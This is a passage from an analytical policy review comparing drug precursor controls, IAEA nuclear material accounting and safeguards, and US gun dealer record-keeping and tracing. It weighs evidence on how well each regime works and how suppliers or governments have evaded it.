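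The market's quick recovery does not settle whether the law or the closure caused the disruption in 1995. The law stayed in force while the market returned to normal, which might point to the closure. But producers could also have adapted to the law by switching to products that combined ephedrine with another medicine, which were still exempt. Mexico's experience in 2007 shows that closing one company can have a large effect, so the closure is a plausible but unproven main cause in 1995. It is safer to count 1995 as one success for law and enforcement combined, which changes the review's tally only from 14 in 37 to 13 in 36. Which of the two was responsible matters more to a government choosing between a new law and more investigators.

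Other data support a real fall in use. In San Diego, the share of arrested men testing positive for methamphetamine dropped from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996, according to Reuter and Caulkins. National emergency department visits linked to the drug fell by 31%, while visits for other drugs rose slightly. The national price series they used shows no increase in 1995, but a brief rise in California could easily disappear in national averages.

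Reuter and Caulkins also argue that a control should be judged by the total harm it prevents before the market recovers, not by the size of the initial drop. A 50% fall that fades evenly to nothing over 18 months prevents about as much harm as four and a half months without any methamphetamine. This would be a large benefit, but lawful buyers keep paying for the paperwork after the benefit ends. No study in the review compares the benefit with the cost to those buyers.

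### Exempt products and new recipes

After 1989, US legislators closed the exemptions for finished medicines in stages. The law that followed the 1995 one extended controls to combination products with ephedrine in 1996 and to products with pseudoephedrine in 1997, but still excluded blister packs. By 2006, federal law limited customers to 3.6 grams a day and required shops to record their names in a logbook, as Giommoni sets out. Each step restricted a product that producers had turned to, or might turn to next, but also brought more ordinary customers under the law.

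Producers can also change the recipe, as American methamphetamine makers did when they switched from P2P to ephedrine. Mexico put pressure on producers to switch back when it cut pseudoephedrine imports from 2005 and banned both ephedrine and pseudoephedrine for nearly all purposes in 2008. *Mexico's precursor chemical controls*, by Cunningham, Maxwell and colleagues, examines whether this brought the less potent types of methamphetamine associated with P2P into the United States. Giommoni and colleagues report that seizures of the most potent form fell by 62% after Mexico's first controls in 2005.

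That looks like a success if you count only the potent form. If producers replace it with methamphetamine made from P2P, some of the fall is substitution. Weaker doses may still do less damage for a while, but producers improve their methods over time. INCB now describes highly efficient, industrial-scale production in North America and has seen Mexican methods appear in South Asia and southern Africa.

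### Chemicals designed to avoid the list

A designer precursor is a close chemical relative of a controlled precursor, made specifically to avoid the controls. The producer buys the unlisted relative and converts it into the listed chemical, so a customs officer who checks the shipment against the treaty tables finds nothing forbidden.

In the year to November 2024, governments reported more than 500 incidents through INCB's information-sharing system, involving 147 different chemicals. Only 18 of these, or about 12%, were under international control, so officials now have to recognise many alternatives to the listed chemicals. The 12% is a share of the kinds of chemicals reported, not of their tonnage, and it covers only what officials noticed and chose to report, so it doesn't measure how much of the illicit supply escapes control.

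Governments reported seizing almost 56 tons of one family of designer precursors, enough to make about 15 tons of amphetamine or methamphetamine, and almost 45 tons of another, enough for about 17 tons of MDMA (ecstasy). The Commission added 16 chemicals from these families to Table I in 2024. A skilled chemist can often make another related chemical before the last one's listing takes effect.

Several governments have responded by controlling whole families of chemicals. When China implemented the 2024 listings, it controlled every ester of the acids concerned, while the treaty named only some of those esters. An ester is a simple chemical variant of an acid, so the broader rule removes many of the easiest substitutes in advance. It also barely affects lawful trade, because nobody needs most of these chemicals.

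Family rules work less well for common industrial chemicals that drug producers can also use. For these, the INCB runs PEN Online Light, a voluntary version of its notification system, through which 66 importing governments regularly receive notice of shipments. In May 2024 China extended its controls to another 24 chemicals outside the treaty, and exporting these to certain countries now requires a letter stating that the importing country has no objection. About 50 countries control unlisted chemicals, but their controls cover different ones, so a trafficker can look for a country where the chemical they need is still legal.

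### Importing the finished drug

Even a country that controls its own chemicals perfectly can have a drug problem if the finished drug comes from abroad. In a 2023 study, the economists Freylejer and Orr measured this effect using the different dates on which US states restricted pseudoephedrine medicines. According to Giommoni and colleagues' account of the study, the restrictions raised the cost of producing methamphetamine in the United States by 114% to 190%, which on its own could have more than doubled the drug's price.

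The price rose far less because Mexican producers took over much of the market. Imports rose from about 60% of supply to between 75% and 85% near the southwest border, and from 40% to between 60% and 75% in the areas farthest from it. Freylejer and Orr estimated that this switch removed 62% to 83% of the price increase that the restrictions would otherwise have caused. If the price of a gram would have risen by $100 without the extra imports, it rose by $17 to $38 with them. The removal formula's "share not replaced" was small here, even though the control had made American production very expensive.

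Cross-border supply caused similar trouble in Europe. Most methamphetamine producers in the Czech Republic were small and used cold medicines, so the country tightened controls on sales of those medicines in 2009. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* found no clear reduction in arrests or poisonings, but more involvement by organised crime and foreign nationals. Giommoni and colleagues relay the explanation that these groups brought in ingredients from neighbouring countries with looser rules. Small producers can't easily do that, so the control may have given the better-organised groups an advantage.

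### The fall in fentanyl deaths

Fentanyl is the most important recent test of precursor controls, and the most disputed. US deaths from fentanyl peaked at more than 70,000 in 2023, then began to fall in the middle of that year. By the end of 2024 the annual rate had fallen by over a third (Driscoll 2026, *Study: Global Fentanyl Supply Disruption Led to Drop in Opioid Overdose Deaths*). In January 2026, Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues argued in *Science* that a fentanyl shortage was the likely cause of the decline, and that Chinese action against precursors had probably caused the shortage. Reuter and his co-author Caulkins had been among the more careful doubters of earlier claims for precursor control, so their support for this one carries some weight.

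Petrova (2026) describes researchers' evidence for a fentanyl shortage in *Sudden drop in fentanyl overdose deaths linked to Biden-era global supply shock*. Dealers often dilute a drug when it is scarce, and the average purity of seized fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in 2023 to 11% by the end of 2024. Fentanyl seizures fell by 37% between the first half of 2023 and the second half of 2024. Reddit users began to complain of a fentanyl "drought" in July 2023. The complaints became so common that moderators banned the subject for a time, and they surged again once the ban ended.

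The comparison with Canada supports the argument. Americans mostly use fentanyl that Mexican groups make and smuggle north, whereas Canadian traffickers import the precursors and make the drug in Canada. If fighting between Mexican cartels or tighter policing at the US border had caused the shortage, the Canadian market should have changed little. But opioid deaths in Canada also began to fall in the third quarter of 2023. Mexican and Canadian producers both rely on Chinese chemicals, so a disruption in China is a natural explanation.

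The Canadian evidence cannot rule out shared causes unrelated to Chinese exports. Both countries had recently come through the pandemic, and both had spent years distributing naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. Many of the people at highest risk had already died.

Much of the case for Chinese action rests on the agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023, after which China removed online advertisements for precursors, shut down marketplaces and warned chemical companies. The agreement may have prolonged a shortage, but it can't have started one, because the Reddit complaints had begun four months earlier and deaths had already begun to fall. Earlier UN controls are a possible cause. Three fentanyl precursors came under the UN treaty in November 2022, and the DEA reported that Chinese sellers grew wary because of China's compliance with updated treaty controls.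 However, INCB's report for 2024 includes China's own listing of the three chemicals among the new measures.

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) retested the argument by region. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the national purity figure rose from 12.8% to 25.8%. If purity drove deaths, deaths should have risen too. They rose by 9% in the West, but fell by 15% in the South, 20% in the Northeast and 45% in the Midwest. When purity fell over the following year, deaths fell by between 44% and 49% in every region.

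Two series that both fall after the pandemic will look related even if neither affects the other. To deal with this, Dasgupta and colleagues removed the part of each month's purity that was predictable from earlier months, applied the same filter to deaths, and compared what remained. They found almost no relationship in the Northeast or Midwest while purity was rising, and a modest one in both regions while it was falling. They also compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation, which has no obvious way of causing an overdose. Its raw correlation with deaths was 0.63, stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity.

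This seriously weakens the purity evidence, but it weakens the case for a shortage less. The DEA had directed its laboratories toward larger, wholesale seizures in 2023 and 2024, and these are usually purer than what users buy. Street purity may therefore never have doubled, and its later fall may also be partly an artefact. If the purity data are that unreliable, the recorded rise in purity while deaths were falling is also poor evidence against a shortage. The regional tests had only 15 months of data for the rise and 12 for the fall, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

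Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl doesn't necessarily mean fewer bags or pills on sale, and that Reddit users don't represent fentanyl users in general. The second objection is fair. The first matters less for deaths, because someone who buys the same number of bags at half the strength takes half as much fentanyl. Sedatives mixed into the bags complicate this, because they carry their own risks and may also lead people to use less.

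Dasgupta and colleagues give a longer list of rival explanations, including wider access to treatment, fewer new users, and a move from injecting to smoking. Some states' death rates had been falling since 2021, which a shortage beginning in 2023 can't explain. But after mid-2023 deaths fell unusually fast across North America, and a shortage explains that better than slow changes in treatment or in the number of users. It seems most likely that a shortage sped up an existing decline, and Chinese precursor controls are a plausible cause of the shortage. It is still very uncertain how many lives the controls saved.

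The decline in deaths has lasted longer than the methamphetamine shock of 1995. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports that US opioid deaths fell from 79,002 in 2023 to 53,772 in 2024. Its partial count for 2025 is 39,931, which will rise as late reports come in. Driscoll notes that the decline has already lasted longer than experts expected, even though producers can still use other chemicals and methods. Vangelov and colleagues warned that "we should not assume that the reductions will continue much longer".

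Data on precursor shipments give some reason for that caution. *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026), from the National Security Data and Policy Institute at the University of Virginia, linked Mexico's new monitoring to a visible decline in shipments. Four months later, the institute's *Structural Shifts in Narcotic Precursor Trade to Mexico* (2026) found that the overall volume had stayed broadly stable since 2020, while the routes, the companies sending the goods and the kinds of chemicals had all changed.

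## Fissile material and the accounting of every kilogram

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which is plutonium or uranium of a kind that can sustain the weapon's chain reaction. Bomb makers therefore have far less choice of inputs than drug producers, who can often switch to another precursor when they lose one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert fissile material from civil programmes to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, are the usual model for proposals to create an "IAEA for AI".

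### Between the mine and the bomb

Uranium ore is too common to control well. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ten tonnes of natural uranium as potentially enough raw material for one bomb, and the world's mines produce roughly 50,000 tonnes a year. Most safeguards don't apply to mining and begin only once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

Bomb design is no better as a chokepoint. American scientists were so sure their simplest uranium design would work that the United States used it on Hiroshima in 1945 without a full test. Governments still keep many design details secret, but inspectors can't weigh or count knowledge.

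The hard part of making a uranium bomb is enriching the uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains the chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and weapon designers want about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually with centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge separates very little, so a plant links thousands of them, and few companies can make the rotors.

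Reactors turn some of their uranium-238 into plutonium, which ends up in spent fuel too radioactive to handle without heavy shielding. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel by remote control and extracts the plutonium chemically. *Findings on Plutonium*, by the Canadian campaign group CCNR, points out that a country with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant, and no stock of plutonium, still has more to do before it can build a weapon.

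Both kinds of plant also have lawful uses. Enriching uranium for a power station takes more than half the work of enriching it for a bomb, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient?* describes countries with such plants as "within arm's reach of nuclear weapons".

### How inspectors keep the accounts

Governments supervise companies in the chemical trade, but under nuclear safeguards the IAEA supervises governments, which may own the plants and employ the people who keep the records. The government that gives the IAEA its information may therefore be the one planning to divert the material.

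A country that joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons must declare to the IAEA all its nuclear material in peaceful use. If it decides to build a reprocessing plant, it must send the IAEA preliminary design information as soon as it makes that decision. Inspectors compare the finished building with the drawings, since a hidden pipe could carry plutonium past every measuring point. They divide the plant into accounting areas and choose where the operator must measure the material that enters, leaves or stays. The government then reports each change in stock, and the IAEA checks the shipments one site reports against the receipts another reports.

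Measurement is easy at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the separate fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, so the operator has to weigh each batch or measure its volume, then analyse samples to find how much of the batch is plutonium. Inspectors take their own samples and test the operator's instruments against known standards.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals and cameras. Inspectors don't need to remeasure a container if its seal is intact. If the seal is broken, they measure the container again to find out how much material, if any, is missing.

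About once a year, the operator clears out the equipment as far as possible and lists everything in stock, and inspectors check the list against what they find. They also visit during the year to look for sudden losses. According to the IAEA glossary, a government could deceive inspectors by replacing real fuel with dummies, borrowing material from another site for the day of the inspection, or exaggerating how much plutonium went out as waste. Short-notice visits make borrowing riskier.

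The targets for this work are based on the significant quantity, the amount of material at which the IAEA cannot rule out that one bomb could be made. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) sets out how quickly inspectors are supposed to detect the loss of that amount. The table compares these detection goals with the IAEA's estimates of how long a prepared government would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts.

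| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

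If a government diverted plutonium metal and had everything else ready, inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be about three weeks late.

The quantities may also be too high. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. By these estimates, a builder with low technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki, with 6 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled builder could do it with 3 kg. The IAEA's figure includes some allowance for losses in manufacture, which narrows the gap between its figure and these estimates more for a low-skilled builder than for an expert.

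### The material balance

At the end of the accounting period, inspectors add up what should be in the plant and compare it with what is there:

*Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 560 kg at the end. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 560 = 40 kg, or five significant quantities.

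A shortfall of 40 kg at a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year is well within normal measurement error, so it may not mean that any material is missing. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% when such a plant closes its material balance, which here is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Because the 1% is a standard deviation, an honest operator's balance would be off by more than 80 kg, in either direction, in about a third of years.

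Marvin Miller, a nuclear specialist at MIT, drew attention to this problem in a 1990 paper on what the industry calls bulk-handling plants, which process material as liquid, powder or gas. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, returned to Miller's argument fifteen years later. It uses a formula that the IAEA itself had adopted for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to detect:

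*Smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × measurement uncertainty × throughput*

The 3.29 in the formula is twice 1.645. Setting the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations above zero limits false alarms to 5% when no material is missing. A real loss must then be another 1.645 standard deviations higher to trigger the alarm 95% of the time. Miller applied the formula to Japan's Rokkasho plant, designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and got a minimum detectable loss of 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities.

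For the 8-tonne plant above, the alarm would sit at about 132 kg. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, the chances of catching a diversion look like this:

| Plutonium diverted in a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 80 kg | 26% |
| 132 kg | 50% |
| 263 kg | 95% |

Taking 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, barely changes the chance of an alarm. Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection, but this wouldn't help much with small losses. If inspectors lowered the alarm threshold until a plant with no diversion triggered it in 20% of years, they would still detect an 8 kg diversion only 23% of the time.

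A better remedy is to close the balance more often. The plant handles about 154 kg of plutonium a week, so with weekly balances the smallest detectable loss falls to about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so weekly inventories would leave no time to run the plant. Operators have instead tried near-real-time accounting, which estimates the plutonium inside working equipment from instrument readings.

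Frequent balances also detect a sudden theft much better than a slow one. Somebody who stole 8 kg over a year would need to take only about 150 grams a week. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random and partly cancel out, but not if one instrument always reads 1% high.

### When the numbers don't add up

In 2001, the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and European inspectors described the plant's near-real-time accounting as fully operational. A few years later, a broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel containing about 190 kg of plutonium. According to Lyman, the loss went unnoticed for eight months. The plant's accountants noticed it before its safety staff did, but the operator then said the accounting system wasn't designed to track material in anything close to real time.

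At a Japanese plant that made reactor fuel from plutonium, powder stuck inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle it. By 1994 the material unaccounted for had reached about 69 kg. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the boxes and measure the residue, but the operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public. Getting the figure below 10 kg took more than two further years.

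Lyman doesn't report evidence of diversion in either case, and leaks and sticky powder are believable explanations. But a government that had taken the plutonium could offer the same explanations. An inspectorate that treated every large discrepancy as a violation would accuse a lot of innocent operators, so in practice the arguments dragged on.

For some years the IAEA used a relaxed target based on what measurements could achieve, but it had dropped this by 1991. Some observers saw the change as a tightening of standards, while Lyman suspects that the change hid an embarrassing result. The expected uncertainty for reprocessing plants hasn't improved since Miller wrote. The IAEA's 2022 glossary still gives 1%, a figure from the 1970s.

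Inspectors now depend less on the balance. They also study the routes by which a particular country could get a bomb and look for signs of any step. A government that diverted plutonium from a plant would have to get it past cameras and radiation detectors, then turn it into metal somewhere. Each step gives inspectors another chance to notice. This approach is a reasonable answer to Miller, although nobody can calculate a detection probability for it as neatly as he did for the balance. It also depends on the government letting inspectors work. Members of the team that designed the safeguards at Rokkasho called "open and full cooperation" the most important reason for their success.

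### What the inspections cost

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification visits and other field activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA's account of its annual statement. That is between two and three per site. The agency's regular safeguards budget was roughly €150 million a year in the early 2020s, or a little over €100,000 per site. This is unusually cheap for a security measure of such importance, mainly because there are so few sites.

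The safeguards budget leaves out what operators and governments spend. Replacing and cleaning out the Japanese gloveboxes cost $100 million, most of a year's global safeguards budget. Plants designed to cut labour costs can also make inspection harder. The IAEA Bulletin (1990) warned that automation and remote handling might leave inspectors with less access to the material.

The IAEA's funding has also not kept pace with demand, according to one of its brochures, and the agency expects its workload to keep growing as more countries build nuclear power stations.

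Coverage is uneven too. The five states that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which civil facilities to offer for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, accept safeguards only on specified items. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA reached formal conclusions on 175 of the 190 states that year. For a country with nuclear weapons outside the treaty, that conclusion covers only the specified items and excludes its weapons.

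### Iraq and the plants nobody declared

Iraq joined the treaty and let inspectors visit its declared nuclear sites while secretly trying to enrich uranium elsewhere. One of its methods used large electromagnets, a technique from the American bomb programme of the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. Inspectors learned how far Iraq had got only after it lost the Gulf War in 1991.

The accounting failed because it covered only the material Iraq had declared, so the accounts could balance perfectly and still leave out a secret plant. Traditional safeguards were designed to detect only one route to a bomb, the diversion of material from declared facilities, according to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare. *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the misuse of known materials and facilities as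 probably not the most important part of the problem.

This makes Miller's 246 kg seem less decisive. A government that wants an arsenal may prefer a hidden plant to diverting material from a declared one, where it would risk discovery every year. A small diversion would matter more if the material were sold to a terrorist group that needed only one bomb, which is one reason Lyman still cares about the material balance.

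Governments responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to sign. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Nuclear Safeguards* explains that the protocol requires states to provide information on everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, gives inspectors access to suspect sites at short notice, and strengthens their authority to look for undeclared work. It is in force in 136 states, according to the IAEA's brochure. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that, even with these powers, it could not be sure of finding every secret site.

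### The Khan network

A secret enrichment plant needs equipment, so supplier countries also control equipment exports. Since the 1970s, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, both made up of exporting countries, have kept lists of nuclear equipment that members should sell only if the buyer accepts safeguards on the material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also lists dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

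Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, got round these lists. He worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s and took designs home to Pakistan, where he helped build its enrichment programme. His network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It bought parts from workshops and dealers in several countries and from a factory in Malaysia, which was outside the suppliers' group. In October 2003 officials intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

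Material accounting couldn't have caught these sales, because a centrifuge part contains no uranium. The export controls failed because ordinary machine shops with the right drawings could replace Khan's few specialist suppliers. Khan could also sell the same drawings to several customers and keep a copy. Political enforcement was also weak. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

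### North Korea leaves the treaty

Material accounting revealed a discrepancy in North Korea's plutonium declaration. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. The agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea refused, and the matter went to the UN Security Council, which did not force the country to comply.

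A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. When the deal collapsed in late 2002, North Korea removed the seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors had raised the alarm more than 13 years before that test, so the failure was almost entirely political.

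The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice. A government can therefore build an enrichment or reprocessing plant under safeguards, accumulate material openly, and leave when it is ready. With better measurement, other countries would know accurately how much material will no longer be inspected, but they would still have to decide how to respond.

### Iran since June 2025

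Iran has not left the treaty, but inspectors have lost access to its most highly enriched uranium. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the IAEA estimated Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not told the agency how much of it survived or where it is.

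The two sides made some progress after the bombing, and in November 2025 the IAEA (2025) said inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But by the following autumn their access had shrunk again. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the Bushehr power station in the latest quarter, and that Iran cited security concerns. Those concerns have some basis, since a second war had begun in February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear facilities.

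In June 2026 the United States and Iran signed an interim accord. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the accord required inspections, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no plans to allow them. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that inspectors still hadn't returned to any of the bombed sites. The agency called the lack of information about the uranium "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

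The report also raises the older problem of unknown plants. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. They still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. A week after the report, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

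The loss of access began as a political failure and has since become an accounting failure too. In July 2025, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, it had been unable for 17 months to check a stock of more than ten significant quantities. Grossi says inspectors would start by checking whether their old seals are intact. If they are, the agency could restore part of the account fairly quickly. If they aren't, inspectors will have to measure whatever they can recover, and a shortfall could mean that uranium was lost under the rubble or that somebody moved it.

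## Licensed gun dealers, sales records and tracing

An American gun dealer has to account for a gun only until a customer leaves with it, and federal law does not require the customer to record what happens to it afterward. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, try to account for plutonium for as long as it exists.

### From the factory to the first buyer

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) licenses the firms that make, import and sell guns. In 2023 these included 56,882 dealers and 7,306 pawnbrokers, according to ATF's *Firearm Commerce Updates and New Analysis*. As gatekeepers, they far outnumber the nine factories that once made the world's ephedrine, and many are small shops.

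The manufacturer of a new pistol must put a serial number on its frame and record which firm it sells the pistol to. Each later licensed seller must keep a record book showing when the pistol arrived, who supplied it, when it left and who received it.

The customer shows identification and fills in Form 4473, declaring that they are the actual buyer. The dealer then asks the FBI or a state agency to check whether the law bars the customer from having a gun. The law bars people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, and people under certain domestic violence orders, among others. Most checks produce an immediate answer, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspections of Firearms Dealers* (2004). If there is no answer after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. If the buyer later turns out to be barred, ATF agents have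 to try to get the gun back.

The dealer keeps the completed form and doesn't report ordinary sales to ATF. The main exception is the sale of two or more handguns to one customer within five business days. Dealers filed 558,871 reports of such sales in 2023, covering about 1.3 million guns, so a report alone does little to identify a trafficker.

When police recover a gun, they send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, where staff contact the manufacturer and follow the sales to the shop. The dealer has 24 hours to look up the buyer in its records, according to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023). If the shop has closed, staff search the records it had to send to ATF.

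Police asked for 1.92 million traces between 2017 and 2021, and ATF identified a buyer in 77% of them. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) lists why the others failed. In 7% of all requests, the police had given incomplete or invalid details, and in 5% the dealer's record was missing. Most of the other failures with a known cause involved old guns or damaged serial numbers.

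### What the dealer can't see

A background check covers only the person at the counter, so it can't detect a straw purchase, in which someone who can pass the check buys the gun for someone who would fail it or wants to stay anonymous. The dealer may still notice suspicious behaviour, such as a companion choosing the gun or a customer returning for several identical ones.

*The Supply Side of Violence*, by Everytown, which campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes a case drawn from a federal indictment. Between April and July 2022, one member of a trafficking group bought about 23 nearly identical Glock pistols in five transactions at a shop in Greenville, Mississippi. The group moved more than 60 guns to the Chicago area, and police recovered some of them in crimes a day after purchase. Six people went to prison, but according to Everytown, the shop faced no consequences. The dealer could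 not have known where the pistols were going, but had good reason to ask after the repeated orders.

Even a careful dealer can do very little after the first sale. An owner who isn't in the business of selling guns can sell one to another resident of the same state without a licence, form or background check, unless state law requires more. The seller may not knowingly supply someone who is barred from having a gun, but federal law doesn't require the seller to check whether the buyer is barred.

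Most traced guns have passed through at least one such transfer or a theft. ATF's *Final Recommendations* reports that only about 12% of the guns traced between 2019 and 2023 were still with the last known buyer when police recovered them. Of the guns traced to a buyer, police recovered about half within three years of that purchase and a quarter within one year. A trace therefore usually gives detectives the name of someone who once had the gun, and they have to find out who had it next.

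### A few dealers and most of the traces

In its 2000 report *Commerce in Firearms in the United States*, ATF found that 1.2% of retail dealers and pawnbrokers accounted for 57% of the crime guns traced to active dealers in 1998. If those dealers were careless or corrupt, inspectors could concentrate on about a thousand shops instead of more than 80,000.

Newer figures are patchier. Vital City's *The 80/20 Rule of Gun Supply*, an opinion article arguing for stronger oversight of dealers, cites an estimate that 5% of dealers are linked to nearly 90% of recovered crime guns. It also reports that six Philadelphia shops sold more than 11,000 guns that police later recovered at crime scenes or seized from illegal owners between 2014 and 2020. The article says 1.2% of Pennsylvania's dealers accounted for 57% of certain crime guns, which is identical to the national result for 1998. The match may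 be a coincidence, but I would not count this as a separate finding without the original data.

Researchers can't easily produce a current national figure because a set of restrictions known as the Tiahrt Amendment has limited ATF's release of trace data since 2003.

Even accurate trace counts can mislead, because a shop that sells more guns normally has more traces. Suppose one shop sells 10,000 guns and police trace 100 of them, while another sells 200 and police trace 10. The large shop has ten times as many traces, but a gun from the small shop is five times as likely to be traced. Garen Wintemute, a physician who studies gun violence, found that the number of traces to California dealers largely followed their sales, although some dealers had more traces than their sales would predict.

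The choice of measure affects which shop enforcement should target. Inspecting the large shop covers more of the guns that reach criminals, but closing it may achieve little if its customers go to similar shops nearby. The small shop is a better place to investigate how a dealer treats suspicious buyers.

Police also choose which guns to trace. By August 2024 about 55% of American police agencies had signed up to ATF's electronic tracing system, and only twelve states and the District of Columbia required agencies to trace every recovered crime gun. A dealer near a city that traces every recovered gun will look worse than one near a town that rarely traces them. ATF warns that traced guns are not a random sample of crime guns, and that some were never used in a crime.

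### What happened when dealers came under pressure

The best evidence that dealers' behaviour matters comes from Milwaukee. Before May 1999, one shop had sold more than half of the crime guns that the city's police recovered within a year of sale. After publicity about this record, the shop stopped selling small, cheap handguns. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices on the Supply of Guns to Criminals* (2006), Daniel Webster, a public health researcher at Johns Hopkins University, and his colleagues Jon Vernick and Maria Bulzacchelli studied this change. They used an interrupted time series, the same method as most of the precursor studies.

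The number of new crime guns from that shop fell by about three-quarters, and the number from all dealers fell by 44%. If the shop had supplied a little over half of the new crime guns, losing three-quarters of that supply would cut the total by about 40%, provided other shops replaced none of it. The actual fall was at least that large, so other shops seem to have replaced very little of the lost supply. Criminals may still have turned to older guns, which the study did not count as new.

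The improvement didn't last. Webster and colleagues (2012) found that new crime guns from the same shop roughly tripled after the Tiahrt Amendment restricted the data behind the original publicity. They suggest that the shop became less careful once it faced less publicity. That is plausible, but with only one shop it is hard to rule out the effect of other changes at the time.

Undercover police provided a broader test. In the late 1990s, officers in the Chicago, Detroit and Gary areas posed as obvious straw buyers, and the local governments then sued dealers who had sold to them. *Effects of Undercover Police Stings of Gun Dealers on the Supply of New Guns to Criminals* (2006), by Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, compared the number of new crime guns before and after:

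| City | Change in new crime guns |
|---|---|
| Chicago | Abrupt fall of 46% |
| Detroit | Gradual fall |
| Gary | No detectable change |

Gary is much smaller than the other two cities, so the study could have missed a modest effect there. Or the stings may not have worked there.

New York City sued 27 dealers in other states starting in 2006, and most of them accepted outside monitoring of their sales. Webster and Vernick (2013) reported that guns sold by the dealers they studied became about 84% less likely to turn up in New York crimes. That figure covers only those dealers' guns, so a trafficker who moved to another shop would count as a success. The Milwaukee study would have detected the replacement guns.

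The evidence for state regulation is weaker. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2009) compared trace data from 54 cities and found less in-state trafficking where states licensed dealers and oversaw them closely. But states with strict dealer laws also tend to have other gun laws and different rates of gun ownership. A comparison of cities at one time can't separate the effects of dealer laws from these other influences as well as a before-and-after study can.

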